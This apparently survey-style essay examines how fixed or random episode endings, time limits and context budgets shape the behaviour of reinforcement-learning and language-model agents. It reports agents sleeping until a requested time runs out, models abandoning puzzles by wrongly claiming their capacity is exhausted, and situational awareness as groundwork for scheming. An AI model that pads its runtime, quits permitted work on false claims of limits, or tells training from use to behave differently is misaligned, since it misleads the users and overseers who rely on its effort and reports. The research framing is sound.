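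Whether the end of an episode represents a real ending also matters for resources that can run out. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test games for several agents, includes an orchard where apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, so a patch that loses all its apples never recovers. An agent alone in the orchard has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch, except near the end of the episode. Stripping the orchard then is optimal if it really disappears at the reset, but if the orchard stands for a fishery, the same policy would destroy the stock, and the agent's score would not reflect the loss.

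### Defecting in the last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player 0. Within a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so self-interested players have a reason to cooperate only if they expect later rounds.

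Suppose both players know that the game lasts ten rounds. Both defect in round 10 because nobody can punish them afterwards. Their choices in round 9 can't change what happens in round 10, so they defect in round 9 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *AI4GCC -- Track 3* (2023), a paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning, points out that training with a fixed episode length creates this problem and suggests drawing the length at random.

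This backward induction assumes that each player is sure the other reasons the same way. A tit-for-tat player instead cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. Defecting only in round 10 earns 32, and defecting in rounds 9 and 10 earns 30. Defecting only in the last round can therefore be the best choice even when defecting throughout is a poor one.

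People often cooperate early in such games and stop near the end. *SODE* (2026) describes a test for whether language-model agents learn backward induction from experience. The test records the round in which an agent first defects in each game and checks whether that round gets earlier from one game to the next.

Selfish reinforcement learning agents often defect from the start, which leaves no cooperation to break down at the end. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of agents on the game Coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. Every step had a small chance of ending the game, so no step was certain to be the last. Agents that pursued only their own reward still learned to take every coin. Pairs of these agents averaged 2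 points each, compared with 68 for agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then built an agent that cooperates until its partner has gained too much by cheating, defects for long enough to cancel the gain, and then cooperates again. A selfish learner paired with this agent learned to cooperate. The uncertain ending made cooperation possible, but the learner also needed a partner that responded to its behaviour.

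### Language models that know the number of rounds

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models play a range of games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the prompt stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9, but never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 99 to 100% and cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round, so we can't tell from its choices whether it took the end into account.

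Gemini's behaviour clearly depended on the end of the game, and it matched the best response to tit-for-tat. Its written reasoning also changed, from frequent mentions of trust and reputation to discussion of strategy and defection.

Claude's lower cooperation in round 10 may have little to do with the game ending. The stronger models faced scripted opponents, some of which always defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated, but only 5% after it defected. Those rates would produce 57% cooperation in any round if about 59% of the opponents had cooperated in the round before. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but says they may simply not apply backward induction here. These models also played each scripted opponent only once per game. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, so the results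 may not hold for newer models.

A model can respond to how a prompt describes the end of a game without accounting for what the last round implies. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens (units of play money) when the prompt gave a probability of continuing than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. Even when the prompt identified the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. Smaller models did not respond to the difference between the two endings.

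### A constant chance of ending

Suppose that after every step the episode continues with probability $q$ and otherwise ends. The agent receives a reward $k$ steps later only if the episode lasts that long, which has probability $q^k$. Without any other discounting, the expected return is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + q\,R_{t+2} + q^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots\right],$$

where the rewards are those of the same environment without an end. This is the ordinary discounted return with $\gamma = q$. If the designer also discounts by $\gamma$, the effective discount factor is $\gamma q$.

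A constant chance of ending at each step also restores the Markov property. The expected number of steps left, counting the current one, is always $1/(1-q)$, however many steps have passed. Elapsed time doesn't help the agent predict the end, so the state doesn't need to include it.

In the Last Moment problem, a jump earns 1 immediately and then −1 for every step that follows. Its value is

$$1 - (q + q^2 + q^3 + \cdots) = 1 - \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

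| Chance of continuing | Average length | Value of jumping | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 steps | 0.67 | jump at once |
| 0.4 | 1.7 steps | 0.33 | jump at once |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0 | either |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | −8 | never jump |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | −98 | never jump |

If a jump is worth making, the agent gains nothing by waiting, because a jump on the next step has the same value and the episode may end first. The agent therefore jumps at once if $q$ is below 1/2 and never jumps if $q$ is above 1/2. It would wait and jump on the last step if it knew the limit was ten steps, but it stays out of the trap when the ending is random and averages ten steps.

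Even with random endings, an agent has an incentive to ignore later losses if episodes are very short. In the invented Hopper example, the lunge is worthwhile at any time if $q^{10}$ is below 0.4, which happens when episodes average less than about 11 steps. If they average 300 steps, the robot should keep hopping.

The prisoner's dilemma has a similar threshold. Against a player who responds to one defection by defecting forever, cooperation earns $3/(1-q)$ and defection earns $5 + q/(1-q)$, so cooperation is at least as good when $q$ is 1/2 or more.

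*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports results from an earlier human experiment that compared games with random and fixed endings that had the same average length.

| Average length | Cooperation, random ending | Cooperation, fixed ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| 2 rounds | 27.4% | 10.1% |
| 4 rounds | 37.6% | 21.4% |

People cooperated more under random endings as soon as a second round was possible. Zheng and colleagues tested six language models under the same conditions. The models also cooperated more when future rounds were possible, but they adjusted less flexibly than people to changes in the game.

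A stated probability helps only if the model interprets it correctly. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. In one match, a Gemini model calculated an expected length of 4 rounds and decided to cooperate. The correct figure is 1.33, because the chance of continuing was only 25%, which is too low to support cooperation with these payoffs. An expected length of 4 rounds would require a 75% chance of continuing, which would be high enough to support cooperation.

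### How test suites end their episodes

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), the paper on the suite's first version, describes tests that pair trained agents with unfamiliar partners in familiar games. If such a game always ended at the same step, an agent that tracked time could cooperate until near the end, then defect when its partners had no time to retaliate. This could earn it a high score against partners meant to reward lasting cooperation.

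This may be why *Melting Pot 2.0* ends many of its games at random. In most games based on payoff tables, such as the prisoner's dilemma, an episode lasts at least 1,000 steps and then has a 10% chance of ending after every further 100, for an average of 2,000. Coins has a similar rule, with a minimum of 300 steps. The paper lists its chance of ending as 0.05% per 100 steps, but this is probably an error for a probability of 0.05, or 5%, because 0.05% would make episodes last about 200,000 steps on average. Other games have a fixed length, such as 2,000 steps for a berry-planting game.

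The 10% rule adds little to how heavily agents discount future rewards. The suite's standard agents use $\gamma = 0.99$, which already reduces the value of a reward 100 steps away by 63%. The rule's main effect is that no step is certain to be the last. The chance of ending isn't constant, though, because an episode can't end during the first 1,000 steps or between checks. An agent that counted steps could defect only at the checks, but the episode would still continue nine times out of ten, and other agents could then retaliate.

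Random lengths also make scores noisier. If episodes average 300 steps with a constant chance of ending, about one in ten stops within 30 steps and one in twenty runs past 900. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained with random endings but tested with a fixed length to compare payoffs more efficiently. The policies were frozen during testing, so they couldn't learn to exploit the last step. Freezing a language model doesn't stop it from exploiting the last step if it can reason about the end from its prompt.

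### Other ways to prevent last-step behaviour

A designer can also hide the time from the agent, vary the time limit, or bootstrap at the cut-off. The table shows the best behaviour in the Last Moment problem in each case, for an agent without memory and for one that can count steps.

| Arrangement | Without memory | Counts steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 10, no time input | never jumps | jumps on step 10 |
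| Limit drawn evenly from 1 to 10, no time input | never jumps | jumps on step 9 or 10 |
| 10% chance of ending after each step | never jumps | never jumps |
| Fixed limit of 10, bootstrapping at the cut-off | never jumps | depends on its value estimates |

Hiding the clock does not prevent last-step behaviour if the agent keeps time internally, as Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world agents did without any reward for timing. It also leaves the aliasing in place. With a limit of two steps, the best memoryless policy is to jump with probability one half at each step, so the last-step behaviour becomes random but does not disappear.

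Experiments with language models often use the prompt to hide when a game will end. The games in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) last at most ten periods, but the models are told only that the number is unknown. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the game lasts 30 rounds and the model is told there is a good chance of another round, which is false in round 30. The prompt includes only the ten most recent rounds, which also makes it harder for the model to count. *The Memory Curse* (2026) instead gives models a high probability of another round, such as 99%, to preserve the incentive to reciprocate and retaliate. A model may still guess that an experiment will stop at a round number such as 30.

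Researchers can also misread results if they forget that they withheld the end point from the agent. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) judged cooperation against the backward-induction prediction for a game with a known last round, but the prompts had not specified the last round. The corrected version treats the game's length as unknown, in which case the observed cooperation rates of 89 to 95% through round 15 can be rational.

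Varying the limit makes the end harder to predict, but if the limit has an upper bound, an agent that reaches it still knows that the step is the last. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10. An agent on step 10 knows that the episode is about to end. On step 9, the chance of that is 1/2, so jumping and waiting are equally good. The agent rarely gets the chance to jump, because only one episode in ten reaches step 10. A safety cap on a random ending has the same effect, although it matters little if almost no episode reaches the cap. If the agent receives the remaining time as an input, varying the limit teaches it to exploit the last step under every limit.

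Partial-episode bootstrapping keeps episodes short and equal in length, and removes the incentive to jump on the last step by counting the estimated penalty from the trap after the cut-off. This requires a good estimate of that penalty. An agent that jumps on step 10 reaches the trap with ten steps elapsed, and no training episode continues from there. If its value estimates depend on elapsed time, through an input or an internal count, nothing corrects the estimate for that situation. In a table of values that starts at zero, the estimate stays at zero, so the jump again appears to carry no penalty. A neural network may carry over what it learned about the trap at earlier steps, but the update rule doesn't guarantee it.

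## How language-model agents judge the time and tokens they have left

Language-model agents work under limits on tokens, turns and wall-clock time. Turns are the easiest to track, because an agent can count them in its transcript. The transcript also contains the tokens, but a model doesn't see a running total unless the developer supplies one. The transcript may not show how much wall-clock time has passed.

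If a model writes at a steady speed and uses no tools, a token limit and a time limit amount to the same thing. Tools break this link. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time over $N$ steps as

$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}\right),$$

where $t_{\text{gen}}$ is the time the model spends writing and $t_{\text{tool}}$ the time it waits for tools. At 100 tokens per second, for example, 6,000 tokens of reasoning take a minute. A command that runs for an hour may add only fifty tokens to the transcript.

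The best way to use a time budget depends on how fast the tools are. Ma and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same time to play text adventure games. When the game responded instantly, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion on the game *Detective*, because it could make more moves. When every move took about 50 seconds, the models made similar numbers of moves and the largest did best.

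An agent with a time limit may need to forecast how long a task will take, estimate how much time has passed, and work for a set duration. It can be good at one of these and poor at another.

### Working for a requested time

The benchmark *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested all three skills on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, software engineering and automated research. To test the third skill, it added an instruction that began "Please work on this task for a full [duration]" and told the agent to do its best over that period.

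Each agent attempted every task three times from a fresh start and was asked to work for a different duration each time. A typical set was 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest requested duration was 60 hours. The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits and set a hidden cut-off at twice the longest duration requested for the task. The agents could check an ordinary clock, so the experiment tested whether they controlled their working time, not whether they could keep time without one.

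The table shows the results for three models, each in its own harness, the software that runs the model's commands and manages its transcript. For the typical deviation, a run that lasts either half or twice the requested time counts as 2×. The last column compares runs of the same task.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical deviation | Increase in runtime when the request is 16 times as long |
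|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9× | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8× | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2× | 12.1× |

When Fable was asked to spend different lengths of time on the same task, it usually ran over the shortest and stopped before the longest. People and Deverett's memoryless agent make similar errors when they reproduce intervals, but Fable's errors have a simpler explanation, because it mostly took as long as the task needed regardless of the request. The requested time had more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

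Fable also tended to start counting late, which makes an agent overrun even if it measures intervals perfectly. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, then paced itself from that reading and answered after 15 minutes.

To find out whether the harness caused the difference, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. They used a slope to measure how strongly runtime followed the request. A slope of 1 means runtime grows in proportion to the request, and 0 means it doesn't change.

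| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Both models followed the request more closely in Codex, but the gap between the models was more than four times as large as the gap between the harnesses. The swapped runs went through a different provider, which can change how fast a model responds. Repeating some of Fable's original runs through that provider hardly changed the slope, so the provider probably doesn't explain the gap between the models.

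### Finishing early and waiting

A run can end on time even if the agent has stopped working. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 Astra runs whose transcripts they could classify. In 14 of these (9%), the agent appeared to finish its work, then ran a command to sleep until time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

Sleeping was more common in runs where the agent had to use tools and ended on time. Astra slept in 14 of the 49 such runs the researchers reviewed, and Sol in 3 of 13. Fable kept working until near the end in all four of its on-time runs, but four runs are too few for a comparison. On one science question, Fable had an answer after about 20 of the requested 75 seconds and filled the rest of the time by repeatedly checking the clock.

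An agent that finishes early has to find something else to do to follow this instruction. Stopping ignores the requested duration, while sleeping satisfies it but probably isn't what the user wanted. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that most users would want a fast answer to a closed question, but would want the agent to use all the time on open-ended work. They don't treat sleeping as evidence that an agent is trying to evade monitoring.

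Extra time often made no difference to the score. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same on nearly two thirds of tasks and higher on only about a quarter. Stopping early sometimes lowered the score. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when the requested time was 15 minutes and 100% when it was an hour. Each task was run only once at each duration, so a single comparison like this may partly reflect chance.

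### Forecasting and looking back

Astra was much worse at forecasting its runtime than at working for a set time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long a task would take, then timed it on the same task in a separate run without a requested duration. Astra's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9, compared with 2.6 for Fable and 3.8 for Sol. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median runtime was 10 minutes for Astra, 13 for Fable and 6 for Sol.

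Most forecasts were too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. The models may have learned about task lengths mainly from descriptions of human work. In a preliminary study, however, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would itself, so it was not simply repeating the human figure.

An agent's time forecasts can be accurate on average even if they don't depend on the task. In an early test on rebuilding programs from scratch, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its similar guess was about four times too long.

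Judging how long a finished run had taken was easier, as long as the transcript contained clues about time. Most transcripts of agents that use tools contain many, such as dates in file listings and running times in test output. The researchers asked each agent how long its run had taken on 23 finished tasks, and Sol's estimates were typically within 7% of the true time. Without timestamps and other explicit time cues in the transcript, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to a factor of about 2.6.

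Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from science questions, where a transcript contains few events to count. On the other tasks, the typical error without time cues was a factor of 1.4 for Astra, 1.7 for Sol and 2.0 for Fable. The transcripts without time cues also left out the models' encrypted reasoning, so missing timestamps may not account for all of the increase in error.

The agents may have based some of their runtime estimates on how much had happened in the run. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of events in the transcript correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates correlated slightly less, at 0.86 and 0.48. Counting events gives only a rough estimate of runtime, and it fails when one command takes much longer than the others.

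A model's internal activity could provide another rough clock. Merzouk and colleagues, for example, decoded and altered a signal of remaining response length. To use such a signal to meet a deadline, a model would also need an estimate of how fast it generates text. Fable wrote about 80 tokens per second in some of the *AgentTime* runs, so a 75-second request left room for about 6,000 tokens. A system half as fast would take twice as long to generate the same text, and the text would not show the difference in speed.

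### Negotiating against a deadline

In a negotiation, an agent has to decide before time runs out whether to accept an offer or hold out for a better one. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, including salary, bonus and start date, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, they deducted time for every message at 150 words per minute.

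At that rate, an average message of 93 words took 37 seconds. The agents knew the rule and could see the whole conversation, so they could have estimated most of the elapsed time by counting words. But with the chat version of GPT-5.1, only 4% of pairs reached a deal when they were told the time limit only at the start. When every message also showed the seconds remaining, 32% did. The offers were about equally generous either way, but the odds that an agent accepted a given offer were more than six times as high with the countdown.

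The same model reached a deal in 98 to 100% of negotiations when the limit was between five and nine turns. The timed conversations without a countdown averaged almost seven messages, so most pairs had enough turns to reach a deal. The two kinds of limit also differ in how they treat a long message, which uses up extra time but still counts as one turn.

In another version, each message included a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency, without stating how much time was left. Agents made more deals with this reminder than with the countdown. An agent could follow the reminder by accepting a reasonable offer at any point, without tracking time, so the result doesn't show that the reminder improved its sense of time. But it suggests that part of the countdown's benefit may come from prompting the agent to hurry.

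Sehgal and colleagues also told some agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each action. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Time limit stated once | Agent told to track time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1, chat version | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

Telling the chat version of GPT-5.1 to track time helped it more than giving it a countdown did, so with that instruction it could act on a deadline without a clock. The same instruction made GPT-5-mini do slightly worse. When the researchers removed the simulated speech delay, GPT-5-mini reached a deal in 98% of the 240-second negotiations without the instruction but only 21% with it. The extra reasoning may have used up time, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

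These models are older than those in *AgentTime*. The benefit of a countdown was statistically significant in only five of the ten configurations tested. In some configurations, the models almost never reached a deal under any time limit, so an effect would have been hard to detect. In others, the models spent so long reasoning that they had time for only a few messages.

Giving an agent timestamps does not ensure that it takes time into account. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe an earlier benchmark, *TicToc*, which tests whether agents refresh information that has become too old. For example, an agent that looked up a share price an hour ago may need to check it again before using it. Agents given timestamps still made mistakes on this benchmark. To act correctly, an agent has to notice the gap between two timestamps, judge how quickly that kind of information goes out of date, and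 decide whether checking again is worthwhile.

### Training with a time budget

Ma and colleagues trained a language model to use a timer. They first fine-tuned it on solutions that larger models had produced within time budgets, then applied a variant of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described in the section on token limits. For a run that takes time $t$ under a limit $T$, the reward is

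$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t > T \\ r_f & \text{if the answer is on time but wrong} \\ r_f + r + \lambda \sin\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{t}{T}\right) & \text{if the answer is on time and correct.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_f$ is a fixed reward for answering on time and in the right format, $r$ is the reward for accuracy, and $\lambda$ sets the size of a bonus for using the available time. A late answer receives no reward, which is appropriate if the deadline is part of the task.

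The bonus is 71% of its maximum when the model uses half the budget and 99% when it uses nine tenths. Using the last tenth adds only about 1% of the bonus, while a slight overrun loses the entire reward, so a model that can't time itself exactly should leave a margin.

The formula also rewards delay. A model that finds the correct answer halfway through the budget earns more by submitting it later, even if it does no useful work in between. Such an incentive could teach an agent to sleep, but there is no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra with this kind of reward.

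During training, Ma and colleagues multiplied the generation time reported to the model by a varying factor to simulate faster and slower computers. This encouraged the model to use the timer, because relying on a fixed conversion from tokens to seconds would have made it misjudge its deadline.

They then tested the trained model with time budgets set to three quarters of normal reasoning time. The table shows the percentage of questions completed on time. All three models had access to the timer.

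| Test | Qwen3-8B | Trained 8B model | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 30 | 53 | 33 |
| GPQA-Diamond science questions | 36 | 52 | 43 |
| MATH mathematics | 48 | 56 | 75 |

The trained model finished on time more often than Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size, and gave more correct answers on all three tests. It still missed the deadline on almost half the questions. Like the trained model, DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer on every question, but it finished only a third of the AIME questions on time, so an agent can read a clock and still fail to adjust its work to the time. These results don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the fine-tuning before it.

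### Context anxiety

An agent may also stop or rush because it treats its token budget as nearly used up when plenty remains. Researchers call this "context anxiety", after the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The term describes behaviour, such as when models stop, how they manage their text and what they write about their limits. This evidence doesn't show that they experience anxiety.

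The term comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, which used it to describe the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Cognition's finding that the model began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions as it approached its context limit. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even when it had ample space. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

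Cognition stopped the shortcuts by turning on a version of the model with a million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens. After using 180,000 tokens, the model would appear to have 820,000 left, rather than the 20,000 left in a 200,000-token window. The usable space was the same in both cases, so the model must have been responding to the apparent budget. Changing only that budget is the same kind of test as giving an agent a false time.

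The underestimates are surprising because Sonnet 4.5 can receive an explicit token count. Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *Understanding the context window* describes how the model gets its total budget at the start of a conversation and an update on the remaining tokens after each tool call. The model writes more text between updates, so relying on the latest figure would make it overestimate its remaining tokens. Outdated counts therefore can't explain the underestimates that Cognition found.

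Anthropic suggested a prompt telling the agent not to stop early because the harness would automatically compact the context, replacing older parts of the transcript with a summary. In a later account of its work on long-running agents, the company reported that compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5. It instead cleared the whole context and started a new agent with written notes on the state of the work and the next steps. This method can lose any information missing from the notes.

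### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied context anxiety with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so the researchers could control exactly how much work a problem required. They gave 270 problems to six models and used a panel of other language models to find responses that described the task as too long or beyond the model's capacity.

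The table shows the share of each model's failures in which it abandoned the task with such a statement. In the rest, the model attempted a solution but got it wrong.

| Model | Failures with a claim of insufficient capacity |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that led Cognition to coin the term, rarely failed in this way. The puzzle may not trigger the behaviour that Cognition saw in long coding sessions, and the detection method misses cases where a model rushes without mentioning its limits.

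Igbinedion and colleagues describe the problems as well within the models' limits, which were typically 60,000 to 128,000 tokens. For the hardest problems, whether they fit comfortably depends on how compactly the model writes. A twelve-disk puzzle requires 4,095 moves, so at ten tokens per move the list alone takes about 41,000 tokens. A model with a 60,000-token limit would have only about 19,000 left for reasoning. The argument that models stop prematurely is therefore stronger for the smaller puzzles.

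After each response, Igbinedion and colleagues asked the model how many tokens it had used. Models overestimated this number by about 24% when their responses showed context anxiety and underestimated it by 19% when they did not. A model that overestimates how many tokens it has used will underestimate how many it has left, which matches Cognition's observation. The researchers argue that the overestimate causes the model to give up. But they asked for the estimate after the response, so it doesn't show what the model expected when it decided to stop.

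Among responses from the same model to puzzles of the same size, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in those with context anxiety. Correct answers with context anxiety were also 54% longer, by an average of 2,323 tokens. Expressing context anxiety may not have caused these differences, since a model already struggling with a puzzle could produce both a longer response and complaints about its length.

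The researchers then fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on reasoning that reached correct answers and showed no sign of context anxiety. In one experiment, they trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers.

| Disks | Context anxiety before | Context anxiety after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
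| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The detected rate fell by more than half with three and five disks, and by 46% with seven. Accuracy improved much less. If each test had 30 problems, as in the main experiment, it rose by two correct answers with five disks and one with seven. Most of the failures with seven disks therefore had some other cause.

Selecting the training examples mattered. A second model, trained on correct reasoning without removing the signs of context anxiety, solved only 46.7% of the five-disk puzzles. On a different task, finding the shortest path through a small grid, the first model improved from 3.3% to 30.0%, and the second reached 23.3%. Most of the improvement on this task may therefore have come from training on correct reasoning in general.

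### Compacting early

Some newer agents can decide when to compact their context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a November 2026 NVIDIA report, Devoto, Vem and colleagues gave four models a command that replaces chosen parts of the transcript with a summary. They also gave the models an indicator of how much of the context budget was in use. In the main experiment, they instructed the models to consider compacting only when usage reached 85%.

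Without that instruction, some models compacted much earlier. The table shows the median share of the budget in use when a model first compacted.

| Model | Budget | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 tokens | 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 tokens | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 tokens | almost never compacted | 16% |

Opus therefore typically started to compact with more than 100,000 tokens still free. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its timing less than the others.

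Devoto and colleagues call early compaction "context anxiety" too, but it may not come from the same error as giving up on a puzzle. These models could see how much of the budget they had used, and a single instruction changed when most of them compacted. They may have been in the habit of keeping the context short rather than misjudging how much space was left. Devoto and colleagues suggest training as a possible cause, since Kimi's developers penalized overly long runs during reinforcement learning.

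Early compaction can also be useful because a shorter context takes less compute to process. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi read 41% fewer tokens in total when it managed its own context than when the harness managed it, and it scored slightly higher on questions about financial documents. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower when they managed their own context without the timing instruction than when the harness managed it. They had less need to summarize with that much space, and doing so may have removed details they needed later. GPT and Opus showed no comparable drop in score.

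With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Opus usually gave its final answer after the first warning that its context was nearly full, although it could have made more space and kept working. The other models mostly compacted their context and continued. When budgets were small, Opus also scored lower with these warnings than with automatic compaction.

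## From a place in the episode to a place in training

An agent that tracks its time limit has one fact about its own circumstances, but situational awareness is much broader. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the term for a model that understands that it is a model in training, what the training will reward, and roughly how the world works. Carlsmith separates general information, such as how reinforcement learning works, from self-locating information, such as the fact that this particular model is in training now. A language model can learn a lot about training from text without connecting any of it to itself.

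The number of steps left in an episode is a very narrow kind of self-locating information. We can rank kinds of self-locating information by how much of the agent's situation they cover, with this one at the bottom.

| What the agent locates | Information it needs | Incentive it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Its place in an episode | the remaining time, or the elapsed time and the limit | the best action, or the value of a state, changes as the end approaches |
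| Its place in a series of episodes | a memory or other trace that survives the reset, and the length of the series | an action in one episode affects the reward in another |
| Training, testing or use | a cue that differs between them | the same behaviour has different consequences in each |

An agent doesn't have to reach the levels in order, and at a given level it can have only the incentive or only the information.

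### Exploring first and exploiting later

Suppose a maze has an exit worth 0.5 and a closed door that hides a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The agent can choose one of them in each episode, and the maze stays the same throughout a series. In a single episode the exit is better, because the door is worth only 0.4 on average. Over $n$ episodes, always taking the exit earns $0.5n$. Trying the door first and then repeating the better choice earns, on average,

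$$0.4\,n + 0.6 \times 0.5\,(n-1) = 0.7\,n - 0.3 .$$

The comparison is 1.1 against 1.0 with two episodes, and 3.9 against 3.0 with six. An agent that sometimes gets one episode and sometimes six has to know how many it will get before it can decide whether to try the door.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) created this incentive with two changes to ordinary training. Their recurrent agents kept their memory when an episode ended, and the return added up rewards over a series of episodes in the same environment. The agents also received their last action, their last reward and a flag marking the end of each episode. This training needs no separate reward for exploration. As the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an agent that maximizes reward over several episodes needs to explore quickly so that it can use what it finds in the later ones.

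In one experiment, the agent had to find a target in an unfamiliar maze, with two episodes in each maze. It earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 per step. In the best training run, successful searches took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, a difference of about 0.53 in reward. The agent clearly carried information across the reset, although it sometimes forgot the target's location and searched again. It didn't need to know that it was in the second episode, because remembering the location is enough to shorten the path.

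The length of the series also affected whether RL² beat algorithms designed by people. On random decision problems, it earned 156.2 over ten episodes, compared with 150.2 for the best designed algorithm, but 1,913.7 over 100 episodes, compared with 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think RL² won in short series because it stopped exploring sooner. An agent trained only on series of one length can learn to do this without keeping track of where it is in the series.

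In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained a much larger agent, AdA, in a simulated three-dimensional world with hidden rules about how objects combine. The paper calls a run a trial and a series of runs an episode, which reverses the terms in *RL²*. AdA trained on series of one to six runs, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Its observations included the number of runs remaining, the time left in the current run and the time until the last run began. AdA therefore received its place in both the run and the series.

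In its early runs, AdA tried different combinations of objects. Once it found a solution, it repeated that solution more efficiently. Its score in the last run improved on more than 80% of the test tasks when it had more runs to practise in. Given only one run, it did as well as an agent trained entirely on single runs, so learning to explore over several runs had not made it worse when it had only one.

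This pattern doesn't show how much AdA used the count of remaining runs. An agent could stop experimenting because it has found the answer, however many runs remain. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by giving AdA a false count, such as one remaining run when there were six, and checking whether it still experimented.

### Incentives that cross an episode boundary by accident

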